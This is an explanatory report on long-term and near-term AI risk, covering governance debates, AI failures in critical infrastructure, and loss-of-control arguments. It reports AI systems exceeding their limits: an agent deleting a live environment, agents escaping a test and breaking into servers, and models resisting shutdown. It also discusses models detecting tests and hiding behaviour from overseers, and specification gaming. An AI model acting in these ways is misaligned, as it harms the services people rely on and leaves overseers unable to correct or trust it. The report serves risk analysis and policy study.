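# Long-term risks from artificial intelligence and how governance can anticipate them

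## What near-term and long-term AI risks are

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that would ordinarily take human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising faces or planning a delivery route. People who study its dangers usually sort them by time. A near-term risk is a harm that present AI systems cause or could soon cause, and that specialists understand fairly well. Examples include a recruitment program that marks women down and a forged video of a politician. A long-term risk is a harm that depends on more capable systems than today's, or that builds up over years. An extreme example is an AI system that nobody can switch off. Long-term risks are usually larger and less certain than near-term ones.

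Rules that a government writes around the failures of one generation of AI may not fit the next. Some policy writers conclude that governments should prepare for near-term and long-term risks at once. Whether they are right depends on the technology, the law, and what "near-term" and "long-term" mean.

### Basic terms

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm. For example, a chlorine sensor that sticks at a waterworks is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely the sensor is to stick and how many people would fall ill if it did.

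The simplest way to combine a risk's probability and severity is to multiply them. Suppose one fault has a 1 in 10 chance each year of leaving 1,000 homes without water for a day, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing the same to a million homes. Each has an expected loss of 100 home-days of water a year. But a water company can supply 1,000 homes with a few tankers and has no way to supply a million, so risk managers consider probability and severity as well as their product.

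Both numbers depend on what an AI system can do and on where people use it. Capability means what a system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone has tested it. The definition includes untested abilities because tests can miss them. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before release. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and companies can build it into many products, unlike a narrow system that only plays chess or ranks search results.

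An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools and with little supervision. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, treats the arrival of agents as a step change for governance, because an agent can do damage when no identifiable person is overseeing it. Critical infrastructure means the services that a society cannot do without for long, such as water, power, transport, payments and health care.

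Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, even if no AI system resists them.

### Sinha's argument

In October 2023 Aditya Sinha, then an official at the Economic Advisory Council to India's prime minister, argued for a longer-term view of AI risk in a short opinion article for The Hindu, an Indian newspaper. Sinha starts from the premise that risks change with technology. Before the digital age, people could share private details at little risk, but data breaches made this dangerous. On this view, the risks of AI will change too as systems gain abilities, and a list of dangers drawn up today will go out of date.

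The European Union's AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating when Sinha wrote the article, ties the seriousness of a risk to the area in which the AI is used. Sinha accepts that this makes sense for critical infrastructure, which deserves closer scrutiny than a film recommender, but objects that some risks aren't tied to an area of use. The article gives no example, but one would be a general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws in software, since it has that ability whether its buyer runs a hospital or a games studio.

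Sinha argues that countries acting alone cannot contain long-term risks. If one large country leaves AI unregulated while others regulate it, that country gains a competitive edge and the others come under pressure to loosen their rules. Sinha points to the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as evidence that states can agree to limit a dangerous technology.

These claims are independent of one another. Risk changes with capability almost by definition, and the open questions are how fast it changes and whether anyone can foresee the change. The objection to the AI Act concerns the design of one kind of law. The claim about countries acting alone is a prediction about how states behave, and someone who accepts the rest of the article could still doubt it. Sinha offers little evidence for any of these claims, as is usual in a newspaper column, and the main illustration is the film *Ex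 Machina*.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), academics in Norway and Ireland, had made this argument two months earlier in a commentary, *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. They used nearly the same examples: water and electricity systems that increasingly depend on AI, a runaway AI that tampers with chemicals in the water supply, and a European law organised too closely around the areas where AI is deployed.

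### Four dimensions behind two words

Sinha's article gives an AI system's malfunction in its day-to-day tasks as an example of an immediate risk. Oddly, a few paragraphs later it discusses a malfunction in water or electricity supply among the risks that arise "over the long term". Other writers would put that second failure in the near term as well. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, lists the spread of AI through health care and transport under everyday or near-term risks.

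In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed how researchers had used "near-term" and "long-term" and found that they conflated several different things. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is far more advanced. An issue can meet both definitions, or neither.

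Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

- **Capabilities** run from the AI systems of today to much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts** run from immediate effects on society to effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty** runs from problems that people understand well to speculative ones.
- **Extremity** concerns scale, and whether to look at harms of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

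Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a spectrum. They are partly linked, since a researcher who looks for the largest harms usually has to accept more speculation. Capabilities and impacts both concern time, while certainty and extremity have more to do with why a researcher picks one problem over another.

Confusing them has led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the exchange as really a disagreement about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now.

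Three cases show how widely a risk's placing can differ from one dimension to another: a faulty controller on a water pump, a welfare agency's biased algorithm that wrongly refuses people benefits, and a loss of control over an advanced AI system. The placings below are rough judgements.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pump controller | Present and narrow | Hours or days | High | Usually local |
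| Biased welfare algorithm | Present, often simple | Decades | High for the errors, lower for their later effects | Many people, rarely fatal |
| Loss of control | More advanced than today's | Possibly permanent | Low | Up to the whole of humanity |

The pump controller is near-term in every respect and the loss of control is long-term, so the usual labels work well enough for both. They do not fit the welfare algorithm, which requires no advance in AI but can do lasting harm. A family that loses its income may fall into debt, move to a worse district and take its children out of a good school, and the children may still feel the effects in middle age. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality, and they warn that researchers who equate "long-term" with advanced AI will neglect such questions. By the definitions above,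 the same program creates both a near-term risk, the wrongful refusal, and a long-term one, the inequality that builds up from it.

*Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 guidelines on AI, still combines date, capability and certainty in a single category. It sorts documents partly by whether they address the short or the long term, and it defines long-term problems as ones that may come with future AI systems and are hypothetical or at best uncertain.

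Infrastructure now looks less puzzling, because Ashby and Sinha are describing different systems. Ashby means the AI that companies already put into ordinary services, while Sinha means "more evolved" systems in a society whose water and power "increasingly rely" on them. The two differ on the capabilities dimension and probably on extremity too, since the failure of one controller cuts off a district's water, while the failure of a system on which a whole country depends does far more damage. A separate literature covers AI incidents in such services.

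Sinha's wording also includes the degree of reliance, which the four dimensions leave out. A country can come to depend on AI in its power grid even if the AI doesn't improve, because utilities buy more of it. Sætra and Danaher describe gradually losing control over water and electricity in this way, and call it a "somewhat longer term" risk. Their scenario is closer to the passive loss of control than to a rebellious machine, and a regulator could track it by counting installations.

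A risk's position on these dimensions can change, which makes Sinha's first claim more precise. The United Nations panel reports that in laboratory settings AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. A catastrophic loss of control remains speculative, but one component of it is now more certain. If capabilities grow quickly, a harm that a government classified as "long-term" because it needed better AI can become a near-term risk while the same law is still in force.

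### Does talk of distant risks crowd out present harms?

The distinction between near-term and long-term risks matters for policy if governments have limited attention, as many critics think they do. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 AI professionals signed it. Sætra and Danaher collected some of the hostile replies. Ryan Calo said people should spend their time on privacy, bias and environmental damage, which are actually happening. Mark Riedl observed that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its purpose was to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act.

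Riedl's complaint about scarce resources and Bryson's complaint about motives are independent. A sincere warning could still use up money that would otherwise go to the victims of biased software, and a cynical one might not distract anyone. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out the complaint about scarcity most fully. Talent, funding and attention are finite, so whatever goes to improbable catastrophes is unavailable for harms that already fall on marginalised communities, and equity has to wait until someone has neutralised the speculative dangers. The paper calls this "deferred justice".

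*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that none of the conditions for a catastrophe from superintelligence has appeared, so scholars should assign it a low probability in the near term. It would put labour displacement, bias and concentrated computing power first. The paper acknowledges that its data end in 2025 and cannot rule out later acceleration. The absence of observed conditions is also weaker evidence of low probability than it seems. How well people understand a harm is different from how likely it is, and poor understanding is more a reason for a wide range of estimates than for a low one. The case for prioritising present harms still holds, because people are already suffering them and no forecast is needed to justify action.

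Sætra and Danaher think ordinary risk management could ease the dispute. They place risks on a matrix of likelihood and impact. They rate human extinction caused by AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in overall impact. An organisation can then respond to each risk in proportion, by tolerating it, treating it, transferring it to somebody else or ending the activity that causes it. They compare this to a chemical company that cleans up its spills this year and also plans for the decade in which its carbon-heavy business may no longer be viable. A government could even accept the extinction warning as reasonable and decide to tolerate the risk for now.

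Sætra and Danaher admit that the chart will not satisfy everybody. Some critics see choosing which risks to put on it as an exercise of power, and think that agreeing to fill it in concedes too much. The chart also organises disagreements over likelihoods but does not settle them, and they describe their own placings as hypothetical.

Critics say that talk of existential risk (here, the risk of human extinction) diverts attention from the present harms of AI. They argue that it inflates investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future and turns legislators towards AI that does not yet exist. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) asks whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms. As evidence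 on legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They find the argument largely unsupported but grant that some trade-offs are real. However, their evidence is a handful of American examples, which cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.

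Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. The two political scientists, at the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered experiments (they recorded their hypotheses in advance) with 10,800 people from an online panel:

- **Study 1**, February 2024: 3,000 people in the United States.
- **Study 2**, May 2024: 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.
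- **Study 3**, June 2024: 4,800 people in the United States.

One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Across the studies, participants rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

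As intended, the frightening headlines raised the belief that AI could cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In Study 1 they raised the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. The rise in Study 3 was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses. Regardless of which headlines they had read, participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms above existential ones on capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally on impact.

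One result does fit the critics' fear. In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the P value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce such a result, was 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The larger Study 3 instead estimated a rise of 0.11 points, well within what chance would produce. The Study 2 result therefore looks like noise, although Study 3 was not an exact repetition, since each person rated all the statements rather than one of each kind. The article's title and discussion state without qualification that existential risk narratives do not distract from immediate harms, but its results section reports only that there is no consistent evidence that they do.

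Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions minutes after people had read a few headlines. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a finance ministry cannot spend the same money twice, and a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of sitting days. The experiments suggest that alarming news does not make the public care less about bias or job losses. They do not show how research councils divide their grants, which bills reach a vote, or how years of such coverage affect what editors consider news. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

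Evidence about legislators is thinner, but it does not suggest that they are preoccupied with distant risks. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by the AI committees of American states with research papers on how people interact with computers. It found that 48% of the papers discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human values, while none of the committee reports did. Misinformation, a present harm, came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. Counting mentions is a rough measure of attention, and state committees are only one kind of legislative body. In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, while a committee of the House accepted that catastrophe cannot be ruled out.

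Voters may also give politicians some reason to neglect remote harms in favour of present ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised them most. Messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group.

Expert bodies face less of that pressure, and one of them did shift its attention. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left those subjects out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Some of these risks, such as fraud and cyberattacks, are already causing harm. They wanted their work to complement broader assessments, including the United Nations panel's report, which came out five months later and covered discrimination, privacy and the environment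 at length.

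## How AI can fail in critical infrastructure

The harm that faulty AI can do in a water or power system depends on how much of the system it runs. People usually have time to correct a mistake if AI only predicts tomorrow's demand, but if it controls the pumps, they may not notice the mistake until homes lose water.

### Where AI sits

Operational technology is the equipment that runs a physical process, including sensors, valves, pumps, switches and the computers that control them. Information technology includes the computers that handle bills and email. Faults in operational technology can injure people. A faulty chlorine doser, for example, can poison a water utility's customers, whereas a billing error only annoys them.

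Current official guidance on AI in operational technology comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. It divides a plant into layers, from field devices at the bottom to the company's business network at the top. AI in the lower layers is usually a predictive model, which learns from past readings to estimate a quantity or detect something unusual. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, typically work in the business layers, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Some modern controllers, the small computers that open valves and start motors, already run simple AI models that detect faults, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state.

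Across water, power, transport and cloud computing, AI has five main uses:

| Use | Example | What a wrong output can do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | A power company predicts tomorrow's demand | The company schedules too little generation |
| Advice to operators | Software warns a railway that a part is wearing out | Engineers replace a good part or leave a bad one |
| Direct control | A controller sets the speed of a water pump | The pump runs wrongly until something stops it |
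| Software maintenance | An AI agent changes the settings of a cloud service | The service goes down |
| Security | A monitoring tool looks for intruders on a network | The tool misses an intruder or locks out an employee |

When AI only forecasts or advises, a person can still step in. CISA describes a hypothetical company that wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails. If the AI is wrong, the company may replace equipment too early, which wastes money but hurts nobody. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

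An AI tool that only gives advice can still cause trouble when people follow it. Amazon acknowledged that one recent incident on its shopping site involved an engineer who acted on inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company attributes the incident to user error and to systems that let the error spread too far, and says the cause was unrelated to AI. Whatever the cause, having a person decide whether to act on the tool's advice did not prevent the incident.

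In *Concept Note*, a plan for new guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sheh and Stanley (2026) expect American infrastructure to depend more on AI in both office systems and industrial control. American officials are therefore already planning for the growing reliance that worried Sinha.

### How a wrong forecast could empty a reservoir

The following story is invented, but CISA lists the weaknesses behind its main steps.

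A town uses 20,000 cubic metres of water a day from a hilltop reservoir that holds 40,000. Pumps refill the reservoir each night, when electricity is cheap. An AI model forecasts the next day's use, and a controller pumps that amount. One spring, a food factory opens and raises the town's use to 23,000 cubic metres a day. The model's training data predates the factory, so it still forecasts 20,000. Engineers call this kind of failure drift, in which no part breaks but the model loses accuracy as conditions move away from its training data.

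The controller acts on the forecast automatically. Each day the town uses 23,000 cubic metres and each night the pumps replace only 20,000, so the reservoir starts each morning with 3,000 less than the morning before. On the seventh morning it holds 22,000, less than the town will use that day.

On the fourth evening, monitoring software detects that the water is unusually low and raises an alarm. The operator dismisses it because most of the software's alarms are false. Suppose the software checks the plant every hour and raises a false alarm in 1% of its checks, or about 88 times a year. If the plant has two real faults a year and the software catches both, only about one alarm in 45 is real. For this reason, CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real faults, and warns that alarm errors distract staff and lead to more human error.

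On the seventh day, people on high ground lose their water. The operator switches to manual control, but nobody on the shift has run the pumps by hand for years. Someone starts them all at once and trips the electricity supply. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

If a wrong forecast by an AI system causes a water shortage, the failure can spread to other services within a day. Hospitals may have to cancel operations, and fire hydrants may lose pressure. A data centre that uses water for cooling may have to shut down its machines, which would disrupt bus services if the bus company runs its timetables on them.

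A float switch wired straight to the pumps would have prevented this by starting them whenever the water fell below a fixed level. Engineers try to put several such barriers between a fault and the public. If a plant has three barriers (a fixed limit, an alarm and manual operation) and each stops nine faults in ten, only 1 fault in 1,000 gets through. That figure is right only if the barriers fail independently. If the alarm software uses the same wrong forecast to determine the normal water level, it will miss this fault every time, and 1 fault in 100 will get through. CISA therefore advises training staff to check the AI against other sensors and against what they can see, hear and feel.

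### The Amazon disruption of December 2025

Cloud providers rent computing to other organisations, so a fault at one provider can stop services elsewhere. In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had a 13-hour disruption. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times traced it to Amazon's own AI coding agent, Kiro, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and its method was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which it was working.

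Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It described the interruption as brief and extremely limited. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which lets customers track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

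The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about how many incidents there were. The newspaper reported at least two outages involving AI tools, while Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. The newspaper's article, reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, includes an earlier, narrower statement from Amazon that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

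The accounts of the December event are compatible. The misconfigured access explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether a competent engineer would have chosen to. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the operator's permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, an ordinary safeguard against human mistakes that also works against an AI agent's mistakes.

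The case is weak evidence of danger. A 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier, which the newspaper did not attribute to AI, did far more harm by taking many companies' apps and websites offline.

### When many systems share one component

A common-cause failure occurs when many systems fail at once because they share a component. General-purpose models make such failures more likely, since many products can depend on the same model.

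Suppose ten water utilities each use a different AI tool, and each tool independently fails on one day in 1,000. If the utilities all switch to a single tool with the same failure rate, it will fail at all ten at once on one day in 1,000.

| | Ten separate tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of utilities failing per day | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that at least one fails on a given day | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
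| Chance that all ten fail on the same day | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³ |

If each tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, ten utilities can expect a combined 0.01 failures a day, whether they use separate tools or share one. With separate tools that fail independently, the chance that all ten utilities fail on the same day is 0.001 to the tenth power, or 10⁻³⁰. At that rate, it would probably not have happened once in the roughly 5 × 10¹² days since the universe began. With a shared tool, it happens about once every three years.

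Ten utilities that share one AI tool have fewer days with a failure than ten that use separate tools, but each failure affects all ten. The shared tool fails once in 1,000 days, while one of the ten separate tools fails about every 100 days, so a manager who counts bad days would prefer the shared one. A utility that fails alone can borrow tankers and engineers from its neighbours, which it can't do when they have all failed too.

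Real systems fall somewhere between these cases. Tools from different suppliers may still run on one cloud provider or use the same underlying model. If only 1% of each tool's failures come from something that all ten share, the chance of losing all ten on a given day is about 10⁻⁵, or once in 270 years. That is vastly more likely than if the tools failed independently. A shared tool may also be better made. If it failed on only one day in 10,000, the expected number of failures would drop to a tenth, but the chance of losing all ten at once would still be 10⁻⁴. To judge this risk, regulators need to know what their utilities share, as well as how often each tool fails.

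### The outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 a shared component at Microsoft failed, and the company's email service, Exchange Online, went down worldwide for almost 24 hours. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports Microsoft's explanation that in July it had installed a faulty fix on its gateway servers, which pass users' requests to services such as email. The defect appeared only with certain traffic and was worse on newer, more powerful machines, but Microsoft had tested the fix mainly on weaker ones. The update spread around the world over several weeks and ran for more than three months without trouble.

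Then two routine problems coincided. Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched its traffic to the gateway that also served email, and an unrelated fault had already disabled nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that Microsoft's systems automatically sent requests from failed servers to working ones, overloading those in turn, and that more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Engineers could not quickly undo a change that was months old, and servers that recovered failed again under a backlog of requests.

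The outage disrupted services that had no part in the fault. In Britain, it affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Some staff went back to paper records, but hospitals still cancelled some operations.

The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country for several hours because a flood of data had overwhelmed its communications network. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a technician had forced through the installation of a new router without knowing that the fibre-optic line had a fault. The resulting error cascaded over a backup copper line. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility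 between two kinds of router. The failure destabilised 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all of them because of the stop. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and controllers landed the aircraft already in the air.

On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, slowed transactions. Customers of other banks also had trouble, which JPMorgan attributed to their dealings with it.

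Three large failures in five days led some people to suspect AI. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact thought superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators found nothing to support this. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the FAA's case, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions* reports no indication that the failures had a common cause.

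Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase investigated themselves, and Bedford's account to Congress was preliminary. Microsoft also sells AI agents, which gives it a reason not to blame one. Still, Microsoft and the FAA each described a specific mechanism that does not require AI. November was also less unusual than it felt. Rob Karas, a CISA official, said his team had compared outages across the internet with the previous 52 weeks and found only a small increase (MeriTalk, 2026).

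The outages matter here mainly because they show that a utility adding AI to its controls is adding it to systems that already fail in ways their designers did not foresee. Microsoft's failure had most of the features of the reservoir story, including an automatic response that made the problem worse, and it happened in one of the best-funded engineering organisations in the world.

### Malfunctions and attacks

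Attacks differ from accidental malfunctions because attackers choose when to strike, look for the weakest site and try again after failing. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to future attacks, and a second backup with the same flaw as the first adds little protection against them. Attackers can target the AI itself, for example by tampering with the data that a plant's model uses, or they can use AI as a tool.

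Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves greater Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, an account by the industrial security company Dragos based on more than 350 files from the intrusion, reports that the attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026. Claude then identified a system linked to the plant's controls as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. The attempts to get into that system failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone reached the controls.

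With AI's help, the attacker got into the office network but did not reach the pumps. The head of another security firm said in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* that AI was lowering the barrier to entry almost to zero. Dragos found that AI gave the attacker no new abilities against industrial systems, but did in hours what would traditionally take days or weeks and supplied knowledge the attacker lacked. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends more of it, so its caution about AI's powers runs against its commercial interest and deserves some weight.

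Malfunctions are harder to distinguish from attacks when AI agents are involved. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, although no one had told them to.

### Why ordinary safety engineering suits these risks

Engineers have long run dangerous plants with unreliable parts, and their methods also work on AI that has a narrow job. A water company can compare its AI model's forecast each day with the next day's meter readings. After a few years, it knows how often the model is badly wrong and can decide how much backup to buy without needing a theory of advanced AI.

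Besides failure records, the familiar tools are redundancy, manual operation and staged rollout. Redundancy means having a second way to do a job, preferably with a different kind of device, like the float switch in the reservoir. The FAA's remaining radio and radar feeds served the same purpose in November. For manual operation, CISA recommends that operators be able to switch every process that uses AI to traditional automation or human control, and that they decide in advance how bad the AI's outputs must be before this happens. In a staged rollout, engineers test the AI on separate equipment, then on a realistic copy of the plant with real hardware, and only then in the plant itself.

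CISA also gives advice specific to AI. Operators should send data out of the plant to the AI where they can, so that the AI has no permanent access to the plant's systems. They should ask suppliers what AI their products contain, and keep the ability to switch it off. They should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. CISA says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can make up plausible but false information.

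This guidance is voluntary and, as CISA admits, has gaps. International technical standards for AI mostly concern office systems, and AI may not meet the strict safety certification that some plants require. Researchers have developed tools that explain a model's outputs, but CISA considers it an open question whether they are good enough for industrial use. NIST is working on a more specific guide for sectors including energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). That guide will also offer practices for operators to consider. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI will be binding, but they do not apply yet.

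### Where it stops working

Each of the four tools depends on conditions that become harder to meet as AI takes over more control.

Failure records are useful only if the system stays the same. To be 95% confident that a tool fails on fewer than one day in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 days (more than eight years) without a failure, because a tool that failed on one day in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of lasting that long. If a supplier replaces the model every six months, the operator can never build up that record. Pooling records from ten utilities would cut the time to 300 days, but only for faults that strike each utility separately. It would not cut the time for faults that strike all ten at once, which are more dangerous.

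Redundancy fails when the backup has the same weakness. Two copies of one AI model will tend to make the same mistake on the same data, whereas two identical pumps rarely wear out on the same day. An operator can buy a different model as the backup, but it may share the weakness if it was trained on similar data.

Staged rollout catches only the faults that appear during the rollout. Microsoft's defect spread worldwide in stages, then lay dormant for more than three months until a particular combination of traffic and missing servers triggered it. Faults in AI agents are harder to catch because what an agent does depends on its situation, and no test can cover every situation. An engineer can list the ways a valve can fail, which are open, closed or stuck halfway. It is much harder to list what an agent with an operator's permissions might do. Before December 2025, few engineers would have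 included deleting the whole environment.

Manual operation requires people who still know how to do the work and enough time for them to do it. Regular drills can keep up the skills, at some cost. Time is the harder problem. A person can fill a reservoir manually overnight, but a system that balances thousands of batteries and solar panels second by second may have no manual mode that a person could use. Requiring human approval does not help much if the requests come faster than a person can read them.

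People also need to understand a failure before they can prevent the next one. Karas described asking an AI to take apart a web application as a security test. The AI broke in, and three testers with 60 years' experience between them could not work out how. They were experts examining their own test, so a small water company would find it harder to explain a real incident.

In the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy says that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. The article gives no source for these figures, and Siemens Energy sells equipment and security to such companies. It recommends mostly old remedies, such as separating networks, giving each account as little access as possible and keeping clean backups. Simonovich wants operators to repair their software faster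 and more often, but expects that almost none can afford to upgrade everything at once.

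## How more capable systems create larger risks

A waterworks can learn from its AI's wrong forecasts because each mistake is small enough that the town can recover. More capable AI could cause harms too large to learn from in this way.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort such harms by cause. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to do harm. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend. Systemic risks arise from the way many AI systems fit into an economy or a political system, even if each works as designed. Grey and Segerie call a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. They argue that such risks must be prevented because there would be no second chance.

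### Decisive and accumulative risk

An AI catastrophe could come suddenly or build up over years. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines a decisive risk as an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

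The usual example of a decisive risk involves superintelligence, meaning AI that is more capable than people at nearly everything. Kasirzadeh's two types differ in three ways:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Rapidly, through almost every part of society | Through particular clusters, such as finance or the news |
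| Development | Accelerates in one direction | Builds up gradually, with partial recoveries |

The cause of a risk does not determine how quickly it unfolds. One person could use AI to create a sudden disaster, and people could lose control of AI gradually by handing it one decision after another.

### Loss of control

Developers cannot write down everything they want from an AI system, so they train it by scoring its outputs and reinforcing whatever scores well. If the score differs from what they want, they reinforce the wrong behavior. Suppose a company trains an agent to handle complaints to a water utility and scores it on how few are still open at the end of the day. The agent can score well by arranging repairs, or by closing complaints without arranging any. Researchers call the second approach specification gaming.

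In a complaints department this causes bad service. To get from there to a catastrophe, several more things have to happen:

1. The system goes on pursuing the score, or some other aim that it picked up in training, in situations that its developers never checked.
2. It becomes capable of long plans, and people give it access to tools such as email, payments and software.
3. Its plans come to include steps that help with almost any aim, such as acquiring computing power and avoiding being switched off.
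4. The people in charge miss this, or penalise it in a way that only teaches the system to hide it.
5. The system gains so much power that nobody can correct or stop it.

Kasirzadeh identifies two ideas that this argument often depends on. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a more intelligent system will not necessarily have better goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people without malice, because they might turn it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

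It also requires, as Kasirzadeh points out, that the system can reach most of society through its connections and that nothing restrains it as it grows. Unlike predators, which starve when they run out of prey, a system that acquires computers becomes better at acquiring more. But governments, rival AI systems and electricity shortages might all restrain its growth.

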